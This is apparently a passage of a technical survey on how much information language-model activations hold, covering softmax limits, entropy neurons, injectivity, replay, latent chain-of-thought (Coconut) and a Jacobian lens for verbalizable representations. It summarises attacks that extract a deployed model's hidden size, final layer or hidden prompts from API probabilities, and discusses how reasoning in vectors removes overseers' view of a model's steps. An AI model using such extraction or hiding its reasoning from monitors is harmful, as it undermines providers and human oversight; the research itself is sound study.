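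Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much a model can read out of one vector. They froze the model and, for each text, adjusted a single input vector until the model could use it to reproduce the text. When scoring each token, they gave the model the correct preceding text. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, got at least 99 per cent of tokens right in book passages of up to 1,568 tokens. For random words the limit was 792 tokens.

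But the amount of information hardly changed. Kuratov and colleagues calculated that, with the vector, the model needed about 4,900 fewer bits to predict the text for books and 4,500 fewer for random words, or some 7 per cent of the vector's storage. The model could already predict much of a book from its earlier words, so the vector had less to supply per token. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) similarly found that the number of optimisation steps a token needs depends largely on its surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that the unmodified model gives it.

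These vectors came from a long search, and a model in ordinary use may never produce one that holds as much. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of vectors that Llama 3.2-1B computed while reading ordinary text. The entropy rose as the text got longer, then levelled off at a value that differed by layer. The estimate relied on a second network trained to re-encode the vectors, so it is stronger evidence that a limit exists than of its exact value. The gap between a vector and a token is still wide. The 4,900 bits that Llama-3.1-8B could use would fill nearly 290 tokens, even if each token carried its theoretical maximum.

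### What passes through the final layer

To produce logits, the model multiplies its final vector h, after some rescaling, by a matrix W with one row per token, giving ℓ = Wh. If h has d = 4,096 numbers, every set of 128,000 logits the model can produce lies in the same space of at most 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a table has a row for every context, a column for every token, and the true log probability of the token in each cell. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that if the table's rank exceeds d + 1, no choice of weights gives the right probabilities in every context.

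Yang and colleagues could not prove that natural language has such a high rank, since nobody knows its true probabilities. They argued that it does because word choice depends so strongly on context. They also built a model that averages several softmax distributions, which avoids the limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test text, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 47.7, compared with 51.1 for the best earlier model. Those models were recurrent networks with vectors of a few hundred numbers, so the bottleneck may matter less for vectors of 4,096.

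The bottleneck limits what a model can express, but it doesn't necessarily hide what the model has computed. In a toy model, h is a single number and W gives three tokens the weights 2, 1 and 0. If h is positive, the first token has the highest logit, and if h is negative, the third does. No value of h gives the second token a higher logit than both of the others. Yet anyone who sees the logits can recover h by halving the first one.

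The same holds at full size if W responds to all 4,096 directions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the softmax function discards only a constant added to every logit, so full probabilities reveal nearly as much as logits. Even without W, an outsider can collect probabilities for many prompts and count how many are independent. Finlayson and colleagues did this through the public interface to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that its hidden vectors had about 4,096 numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used the same mismatch between a small hidden dimension and a large vocabulary to extract a model's final layer. An outsider can recover h up to a change of coordinates from probabilities alone, and h itself if they also have W.

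Probabilities also reveal the text that led to them. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a trained system can often recover a hidden prompt from the probabilities for the next token. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by combining probabilities from several steps. Because the outputs have low dimension, they could compress each distribution without loss.

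Much more information is lost when the sampling program draws one token. An observer would need about 5,000 independent draws from the same state to tell whether it gives a token a 26 per cent chance or a 24 per cent chance, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. In ordinary use, the program draws only one token before the model moves on to a new state. If the program always picks the most likely token, even unlimited repetition doesn't help, because it picks the same token whether that token's probability is 70 per cent or 40 per cent.

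### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some directions in the final vector barely affect the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found about a dozen such directions among the 768 in GPT-2 Small (2019). They call these directions an "effective null space" of W. Certain neurons in the last layer have unusually large weights and write almost entirely into this space. This is puzzling because training normally penalises large weights, and these appear to have almost no effect.

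The explanation is LayerNorm, the rescaling step just before W. LayerNorm divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, so a neuron that adds length in a direction with no effect on W's output still shrinks the components that do affect it. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the output has length 4 and produces logits of 3, 2 and 0. If a neuron adds a component of length 3 at right angles, the total length rises from 4 to 5, and the rescaled logits become 2.4, 1.6 and 0. The order stays the same, but the model becomes less confident, with the probabilities changing from 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent to about 65, 29 and 6 per cent.

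Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing each neuron at its average value, once with LayerNorm free to adjust and once with its scale held constant. For six of these "entropy neurons", fixing the neuron changed the model's prediction error much less when the scale was held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the scale constant made no significant difference. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as LLaMA2 7B.

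In an experiment directly relevant to self-monitoring, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. On the second pass, the model can predict each token by copying, and its confidence rises. When they capped one entropy neuron at its average level from the first pass, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but prevented large errors when the model was confidently wrong. Disabling the attention heads that find and copy repeated text reduced the neuron's activity, which suggests that it responds to a signal from those heads.

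A neuron that detects the model's own copying and lowers its confidence would be a monitor in the sense used here. The evidence is preliminary because the neuron might be tracking repetition in the text rather than how the model handles it. Stolfo and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on proxies for confidence and that effects varied across models. Whatever the neuron tracks, how it affects the output is clear. Its effect would be visible to someone with the full probabilities, much as two exact readings revealed m, but usually not to someone who sees only the most likely token, because the neuron rarely changes which token that is.

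### If the text determines the state

A critic can reply that readers need not rely on the output alone. In a deterministic model, the weights θ and the text so far s, including the prompt and all sampled tokens, determine every activation. The internal state h therefore has zero conditional entropy, H(h | θ, s) = 0, and adds no Shannon information to the weights and the text. The same was true of the monitor m before it had any feedback. The display did not reveal m's value, but anyone who knew the design, the starting state and the displayed values could work it out.

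These conditions may not hold in practice. Users may not have the weights or the system prompt. Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's interface could return different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because different hardware handled it. These are limits of access and engineering, and a developer with the weights, the complete text and a controlled computer can remove most of them.

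*State over Tokens* (2025) compares the tokens of written reasoning to a saved state from which the model can continue, rather than a log of what it did. It argues that different computations can lead to the same text. This is true of a piece of text taken alone, since different models or prompts can produce the same sentence. But only one computation is possible once the model and all the earlier text are fixed, so the paper doesn't contradict the critic.

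### What injectivity shows

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the critic's case. It proves that the function from prompts to the final vector at the last token is almost certainly injective, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors. The computation is deterministic, so the vector contains nothing beyond the text and the weights, and injectivity means that it also preserves all the information in the text. In Shannon's terms, the vector and the text are, for a given model, two encodings of the same information.

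The proof treats the distance between the vectors for two prompts as a function of the weights. Because the operations in a standard transformer are all real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that a finite number of training steps cannot move the weights into the measure-zero set.

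They also looked for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same last-token vector, and found none among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) in any of six models. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the computed vector matches the observed one. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

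SIPIT needs the model's weights and the vector at every position of a layer. The last position's vector alone is in principle enough to recover the input, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

The theorem also assumes real numbers, which have unlimited precision. On an actual computer, a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can take only 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a vector, although the tests found no such pair. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that attention, normalisation and other components are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, and that language models are invertible only when the allowed inputs are suitably restricted.

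For self-monitoring, the theorem's main limit is that it covers the step from text to internal state, not how much of that state reaches the output. A model could keep every word of its prompt in its final vector and still answer "yes" to a million different prompts. The theorem also guarantees only that two vectors differ, not that the difference is large enough for any later layer to use. It gives no reason to think that a model can report what its vectors contain.

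### Counting what an observer can use

The critic counts a fact as available if someone with unlimited time could calculate it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's terms, the message may contain everything about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decode it, but it contains almost no usable information for an officer who can't break the code.

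Their measure starts from a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Suppose the observer wants to predict Y from X. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) that any method f in V can achieve, where f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the true answer. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

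The symbol ∅ means that the observer sees nothing. If V contains every possible method, the measure becomes ordinary Shannon information.

Suppose that a monitor inside a model flags half of its calculations as unreliable, and an observer wants to know whether a particular calculation was flagged. Without evidence, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the answer from the weights and the text, which together provide the full bit. A person who reads the text and guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the text provides that person with only 0.03 bits. If a simple classifier with access to the activations is right 95 per cent of the time, it gets about 0.71 bits from them.

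A model's activations are computed from the text, so by the data processing inequality they cannot carry more Shannon information about anything else than the text does. They can carry more usable information, because the model has done computation that the observer could not do. Decoding a message can increase usable information in this way, and so can the layers of a neural network. The activations therefore add nothing for an observer who can recompute them, but they can add a great deal for a reader who sees only the transcript. A later layer of the model has an advantage over that reader because it already has access to the result.

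Shannon information is hard to estimate for long vectors, but Xu and colleagues prove limits on the estimation error for usable information when V is simple enough. Usable information can also be measured for individual cases, where it can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the observer would have predicted better by ignoring the input. For example, a status line that reads "OK" during a fault can make a supervisor's prediction worse.

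The drawback is that "richer than its outputs" becomes a claim about a particular observer. A developer who has the weights and can replay the computation belongs to a much larger V than a user, and may learn nothing from the state that the saved text doesn't already provide. The choice of V also affects comparisons between machines. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses V to limit how complex a translation between two networks' internal representations may be. A strict limit would allow the engineer's conversion table between two robots' labels but rule out a translation that required rebuilding one robot's whole perceptual system.

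A reader's limits can also make a message much longer than its bit count suggests. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that a language-model agent would need a minimum of 110 to 281 bits of memory to keep track of the situation in a set of test tasks. That would fit into 7 to 17 tokens at full capacity, but the model reading the memory needed about 20 tokens of ordinary language for each component of the situation. A more compact code cut this to about 10.5 tokens per component, but the model decoded it less reliably.

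## Short-lived records and long-term memory

A system needs enduring records to compare its own states at different times. Sloman distinguishes these records from the transient results of ordinary program tests. A thermostat that reads 21 degrees can detect whether the room is warming up only if it has kept an earlier reading. Sloman also notes that enduring information can be about transient events. For example, an engineer can read a log entry about a one-millisecond voltage spike a year later.

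### Trace buffers, samples and summaries

Programmers often have a program record its events in a trace buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. Once the buffer is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest. Suppose the monitor in a route planner writes 200 events a second to a buffer with 10,000 entries. The buffer then holds the last 50 seconds in full detail and nothing earlier. That is often enough to explain a crash, because the cause usually comes shortly before it.

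The same memory covers a longer period if the monitor records less. If it samples one event in 100, the 10,000 entries cover 83 minutes, but an event that happens only once has a 99 per cent chance of going unrecorded. If it instead stores two numbers a minute (the number of routes tried and the length of the best one so far), the 10,000 entries cover almost three and a half days.

Of these designs, only the summary lets the planner reliably detect, as in Sloman's example, that it has come no closer to solving its problem. To tell whether an hour of search has achieved nothing, the planner compares its current best route with the one from an hour ago. The trace buffer has no entry that old, and the samples may have missed the moment when the best route changed. However, the system can later compare only what the designer chose to store in the summary, and this designer did not think to store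 which search method found the best route.

A system can notice a change with even less memory. Suppose it keeps one running average, a, and replaces it with 0.9a + 0.1x after each new reading x. If a motor's temperature has been steady at 40 degrees and jumps to 50, the average moves to 41 and then to 41.9. The system can detect the jump from the gap between the reading and the average, which is first 9 degrees and then 8.1. After 50 readings the gap is only 0.05 degrees, and the system no longer has any sign that the motor was cooler.

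A robot that reflected on its own perception would face similar choices. Sloman holds that it would have to access and record some of the contents of its perceptual processing. It would also need different access routes and forms of representation to notice that it was looking down at a river than to notice the constantly changing details of the rapids. One short description of the overall view could suffice for several minutes, but a record of the rapids would fill a trace buffer in moments.

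### Sperling's letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling published *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, which introduced a way to measure a short-lived record in people. He flashed up to twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to report all twelve managed between four and five. In other trials, a high, medium or low tone played after the letters had vanished indicated which row to report. People then got about three of the row's four letters right.

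Because people could not know in advance which row the tone would indicate, they must have held about three-quarters of every row when it sounded, or about nine letters in all. They could not report all nine because the record faded while they were reporting the first few. When Sperling delayed the tone, the advantage of reporting one row shrank within a few tenths of a second and was almost gone after one second.

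People in experiments like this often say that they saw all the letters, and Ned Block concludes that they consciously experienced more of them than they could access and report. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett replied in *Consciousness Cannot Be Separated from Function* (2011) that the brain may have held the letters unconsciously until the tone drew attention to one row. People who had the impression of seeing everything might then have been aware that letters were there, but not of which letters they were. They also object that no experiment could confirm an experience that the rest of the mind cannot access, since any evidence for it has to come through some form of access.

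Both sides can accept that the information was still in the brain when the tone sounded. A test of a machine's memory only has to show that the information was still in the machine when the question was asked, so the tester must choose the question after the processing has finished. If the system correctly answers a fraction p of questions drawn at random from N possible ones, after a correction for lucky guesses, then it held the answers to about pN questions, even if it could never have given all those answers.

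Transformers suit this method well. Attention at each position cannot use later positions, so a question at the end of a text has no effect on how the model processed the text before it. An experimenter can also copy the model's state and ask each copy a different question, whereas Sperling got one row per display. But the earlier text stays in the model's context, unlike Sperling's letters, which vanished. A correct answer about that text may show only that the model reread it, so testing a model's recall of its own earlier states requires a question that can't be answered from the text alone.

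### What a transformer keeps between tokens

Once the sampling program has drawn a token, the software keeps the token and the key-value cache but discards the logits and most of the activations. Each layer computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, and only the same layer can read them at later positions. For example, layer 20 at position 50 can use what entered layer 20 at position 10, but not what layer 25 computed there.

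Within the network, information can pass to later positions and higher layers, but never to lower layers. Suppose that layer 30 of a 32-layer model detects a conflict between two interpretations of a sentence. At every later position, only layers 31 and 32 can read the record of that conflict, whereas a result from layer 5 is available to 27 layers. The cache holds only what each layer takes in, so the last layer's output never enters it. The model's final results can reach its early layers only through the sampled token.

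The cache lasts much longer than a typical trace buffer. It normally keeps every entry for the whole conversation, although some models drop the oldest entries or limit certain layers to recent ones. When the software discards the context, nothing of the conversation remains in the model, because ordinary use doesn't change the weights. Anything that survives has been saved by someone, usually as text. Some assistants also write notes to a separate file and read them in later conversations. Like the planner's minute-by-minute log, these notes last but contain only what the assistant selected.

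Storage costs help explain why providers save text and not activations. A residual-stream vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 8,192 bytes, so saving one after each of 32 layers takes about 262 kB per token.

| What to save | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | 4 bytes | 4 MB |
| Residual vectors after 32 layers | 262 kB | 262 GB |
| Keys and values at full width | 524 kB | 524 GB |
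| Keys and values at a quarter of the width | 131 kB | 131 GB |

The last row applies to models in which groups of four attention heads share one set of keys and values. The residual vectors for a million tokens would fit on an ordinary disk. But a service that processed a billion tokens a day would need 262 terabytes of new storage daily for the vectors, compared with 4 gigabytes for the tokens.

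### Replaying a past state

A developer who has the weights and the text can usually avoid storing past states by recomputing them on demand, which is called replay. The developer loads the same model, feeds in the saved tokens and reads off the vectors at the layers of interest. The random draws don't need to be repeated, because the saved tokens record their results. Replay is also faster than the original run, because all the tokens are known in advance and the model can process them in parallel. In a deterministic model, the weights and the text determine every activation, so saving 4 MB of tokens is enough to recover 262 GB of vectors.

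Replay also removes the main weakness of a summary, which is that someone has to decide in advance what to keep. A researcher who invents a new test for hidden uncertainty in 2027 could apply it to a conversation from 2026. Nobody can return a brain to an earlier state, so Sperling could not go back to the moment before the tone and ask about a different row. He had to flash new letters. Engineers can sometimes rerun a robot's software on its sensor data, but only if the robot stored the data. No later computation could recover the readings that Deep Space 1 left out of its alarm records.

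Exact replay can fail because computers work with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. BF16, a sixteen-bit format common in language models, cannot represent 257. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each addition rounds back down, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Higher precision makes such differences smaller, but it doesn't guarantee identical results (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

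The order of addition can change even when the user's request stays the same. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to dynamic batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The processor splits long sums differently depending on the batch size, so a user's result may depend on how busy the service is. Small differences then spread through the layers and into later tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests, on 12 combinations of hardware and settings, of models that always chose the most likely token. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 per cent, and reasoning models' answers diverged within about the first 100 tokens on almost every problem.

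Replay is more reliable than these results suggest. In the tests, each model wrote its own text, so once one token differed, the rest could diverge too. Replay supplies the saved token at every position, so the text stays the same. The recomputed vectors should usually be very close to the originals, though not identical. The difference matters when a value is close to a threshold. For example, a monitor that reacts to values above 0.5 could react during replay if the original value was 0.4999.

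Larger errors are possible in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice of sub-networks can depend on which other requests are in the batch. Replaying one user's conversation exactly might therefore require other users' requests too.

Engineers have written low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that one set of these routines makes matrix multiplication about 20 per cent slower, and that the results still depend on the type of processor. *DiFR* concludes that if the model, software and device are all fixed, an auditor can rerun the model once and check that the tokens or logits match exactly.

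No numerical technique helps if the model's weights or part of its input are missing. The provider may have deleted an old model's weights, or the saved transcript may omit the system prompt, an image or a document that the model consulted. Even a complete transcript can yield the wrong tokens if it stores characters instead of token IDs, because the same string can often be split into tokens in more than one way.

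### Feeding back a vector instead of a token

Reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token they write goes back in at the first layer. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) replaced some of these tokens with vectors, a method they call Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). For a set number of steps, the program feeds the vector from the model's final layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The first layer then receives everything in the vector, including what a single token would have left out.

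Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on examples with written reasoning. In the first stage, the model learned to write every step. At each later stage, they replaced one more step, starting from the beginning, with one or two vectors, and scored the model only on the remaining text. The model only had to produce vectors that helped it predict that text, so it had no incentive to store the deleted words themselves.

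ProsQA is a set of puzzles about made-up categories. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug and every wug is a blicket, then ask whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. The solver has to find a path through a network of such statements, many of which lead nowhere. Coconut got 97.0 per cent right, compared with 77.5 per cent for a model that wrote its reasoning in words and 76.7 per cent for one that answered at once. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, written reasoning scored highest at 42.9 per cent, followed by Coconut at 34.1 per cent and immediate answers at 16.5 per cent. These results fit the trade-off described in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), in which committing to a token allows precise calculation but risks an early mistake.

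To find out what the vectors encoded, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words partway through and recorded the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle, the statements placed Alex directly in four categories, so the search had four possible first steps. After one vector, "lempus" was the most likely, with a probability of 0.33. After two, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87, and it follows from "grimpus", one of the other three categories. A program that picked the most likely token would have committed to "lempus" at the first step. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which explores all paths of a given length before trying longer ones.

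Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out such a search. The task is to decide which of two nodes in a network is reachable from a starting node r. Let V_c be the set of nodes reachable in at most c steps, and let u_v be the vector for node v. All these vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another. With suitable weights, the model's vector after c steps is

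t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every v in V_c

Suppose r leads to a and b, a leads to c, and b leads to d. The starting vector is r. The next is (r + a + b)/√3, and the one after that is (r + a + b + c + d)/√5. To test whether d is reachable, the model takes the dot product of the last vector and d's vector. The result is 1/√5, or about 0.45. For a node that r cannot reach, the result is zero.

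The first layer copies the two ends of each link in the network to a single position. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every link whose starting point it already contains and adds the nodes at the far ends. A feed-forward network then removes faint traces of other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. The last vector alone therefore shows which nodes are reachable, but not the path to them, such as whether the search reached d through a or through b.

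This search takes as many steps as the longest path needed to connect two nodes in the network. For a network of n nodes, the best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in tokens takes a number of steps proportional to n². Zhu and colleagues did not prove that a faster method using tokens is impossible, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Their construction also needs vectors with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, and the vectors in the large models described earlier are shorter than that.

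Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them, while a 12-layer model that reasoned in words solved 83 per cent. The trained vectors resembled reachable nodes much more than unreachable ones, and most resembled those on the correct path. The same happened when Zhu and colleagues trained a model to name a random node at the current distance instead of the next node on the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) uses the same task to study how training produces such vectors.

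### Whether the vectors do the searching

Hao and colleagues' own comparisons show that the gradual removal of written steps during training accounts for nearly all of Coconut's improvement on ProsQA. They trained a version on the same schedule but with a fixed marker in place of each vector, so that no result went back to the first layer. It scored 96.6 per cent, against 97.0 for Coconut, and a version with neither vectors nor markers scored 95.5. Feeding back vectors did help on GSM8k, where Coconut scored 34.1, the version with markers 24.1 and the version with neither 21.6.

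The pattern that looks like a search doesn't depend on the vectors either. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found it equally in a model with fixed markers. When they kept the vectors but shuffled some of the training stages, the pattern reversed, and the probability of the right nodes fell with each step.

Aswal and colleagues also removed the vectors from trained models at the moment of answering. Coconut's accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent on the puzzles, but from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on arithmetic. In another test, they swapped in a different problem and then restored the vectors from the original one. This moved the model much of the way back towards its original answer on arithmetic, but had almost no effect on the puzzles. When they decoded the arithmetic vectors, however, they seldom found two intermediate results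 in the same vector. The apparent parallel search thus comes from the puzzles, which the model can solve without its vectors, and there is little sign of it on arithmetic, where the model relies on them.

Models that process images give similar results. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that four designs that reason partly in vectors kept roughly the same accuracy under at least one method of replacing those vectors with uninformative ones. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) attributes much of Coconut's success to shortcuts in the training data. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) identified a likely shortcut. In Coconut models built on GPT-2, the final answer was already the most likely category before the first vector and remained so throughout. The models seem to have solved the puzzle while reading it and then carried the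 answer forward.

Pretrained models are also poor at preserving several possibilities blended into one input vector. In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) blended the input vectors for three words for things of different colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", in proportions of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and asked the model for the colour. A model that preserved the blend would have given "red" a probability of 50 per cent, but the average was 99.5 per cent. Networks with the same design but random weights distorted such blends much less, so training causes most of the distortion. Larger Qwen3.5 models preserved blends less well than smaller ones.

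Backour shows that a blend can be lost even if the network passes it on perfectly. Suppose a model feeds back a mixture of two tokens, with weight w on the first, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an even mixture and 1 or −1 for a single token. If neither token has an overall advantage, the softmax function turns u into

u′ = tanh(Lu/2)

where L measures how differently the model would continue after each of the two tokens. If L is above 2, small differences grow. With L = 4, a 55/45 mixture becomes about 97/3 in five steps. If L is below 2, they fade. With L = 1, a 70/30 mixture becomes about 51/49 in five steps, and nobody can then tell which token was ahead. In the two models that Backour measured, L was mostly above 2.

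These results concern blends of ordinary token vectors, whereas a Coconut model can learn its own code for several branches. The feed-forward network in Zhu and colleagues' construction resets all the weights to be equal at every step, which can prevent such a collapse. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA and found signs of several branches in one vector. Removing the vectors reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. Guessing between the two candidates would score 50 per cent, so the removal probably also disrupted how the model gives its answer. Even so, the drop is much larger than in fine-tuned models, which lost at most one point.

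The width of the vector mattered more than the number of layers. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0 per cent, while one with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4 per cent. Together, the experiments support the claim that one vector can hold several search branches in small models that learn to reason this way from the start, but they give little support for it in models that first learned to predict text, as nearly all models in use did.

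Even in the small models, a vector that holds several branches of the search represents the puzzle, not how the model is handling it. It would contribute to self-monitoring only if a later computation assessed the search itself, for example by detecting that no branch had come closer to either candidate.

When a model reasons entirely in vectors instead of written steps, the transcript contains only the question and the answer. Aswal and colleagues warn that overseers then lose the main evidence they now have of how a model reached its conclusion. Someone with the weights can recover the missing steps by replaying the run, because Coconut makes no random draws while it reasons in vectors. But rounding errors are a greater threat to this kind of replay, because a saved token gives an exact starting point at every position, whereas an error in one vector enters the next step and may grow. A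 provider could prevent this by saving the vectors that the model feeds back. Six of these vectors, at 4,096 numbers each, take 49 kB, compared with 1.6 MB for the vectors after all 32 layers at the same six positions.

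## Which internal representations a language model can put into words

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method called the Jacobian lens. It finds which contents of a model's vectors the model could put into words if a user asked the right question. Replay can recover a model's past vectors, but it doesn't show which contents these are. The part of the activations that the lens picks out is called the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents tests mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

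The J-space was small, but both the model's reports of its silent choices and many of the intermediate steps in its reasoning depended on it. Much skilled behaviour, such as writing fluent Spanish or breaking lines at the right width, did not depend on it.

### From a small change to a list of words

Changing one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t can change the final vectors at that position and later ones. If the first change is small enough, the resulting changes are proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes them. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number at layer ℓ. Multiplying the change in a final vector by W, the matrix that converts final vectors into logits, gives the change in every token's score.

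The Jacobian is different for every text. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. They then averaged over the passages, over the position t of the change, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this average, rescale it and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

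The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token also has a lens vector, its row in the matrix WJ_ℓ. This vector is the direction at layer ℓ in which a small step raises that token's score most, on average. For Sonnet 4.5, the default lens measures effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context. Suppose a unit step along direction u raises the score of "Spanish" by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 in three passages, while the same step along direction v changes it by 3, −2 and −1. In the first passage, v has five times the effect of u. Over all three, u averages 0.6 and v averages 0, so the lens detects u but not v. Gurnee and colleagues want directions like u, which make the model more likely to say "Spanish" whenever the subject comes up. However, the lens would miss v even if v were important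 in one calculation.

Two older methods also turn intermediate vectors into tokens. The logit lens applies W directly, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer, and it gives mostly noise in earlier layers. The tuned lens learns a separate conversion for each layer by predicting the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer too early and miss the steps before it. In six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered those concepts most reliably, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. It recovered the concepts better than the older methods even with an average over only ten passages.

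### How few lens vectors make up the J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so a weighted sum of lens vectors can reproduce any activation. The definition of the J-space therefore limits how many lens vectors a sum may use. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25, each with a weight of zero or more. The J-space is the set of all vectors that these sums can produce, and an activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set.

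In a plane with three lens vectors and a limit of one, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. If the nearest ray ran along the horizontal axis, the vector (3, 4) would have a J-space component of (3, 0) and a remainder of (0, 4). The component would account for 36 per cent (9/25) of the vector's squared length. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never explained more than 10 per cent of the activations' variance beyond what random directions would explain.

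The lens gives readable results only in some layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the top tokens are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, they name ideas that persist across several positions, and about 25 lens vectors are typically active. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to produce. When Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to count to five and introspect deeply, the middle layers showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

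### Changing what the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" lens vector with an equally large one along the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

This result alone is unsurprising, since a lens vector is by definition a direction that makes a word more likely. It doesn't show whether another representation of rugby would have worked as well. To test this, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the model's activation after a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component, made of up to 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6 to 7 per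 cent of the vector's variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

They repeated the swap with each part scaled to the same size and counted how often the new item reached the model's five most likely answers. This happened in 59 per cent of trials with the J-space component, 5 per cent with the remainder and 88 per cent with pure lens vectors. The remainder had no effect when they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, so its small influence came from later layers writing the concept into the J-space. Because of this scaling, the comparison shows how effective each part is at a given size, not how much it contributes at its natural size.

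The model can also change the contents of its J-space on instruction. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in the lens midway through the word "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence was the same in both cases. But just mentioning a concept brought it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference.

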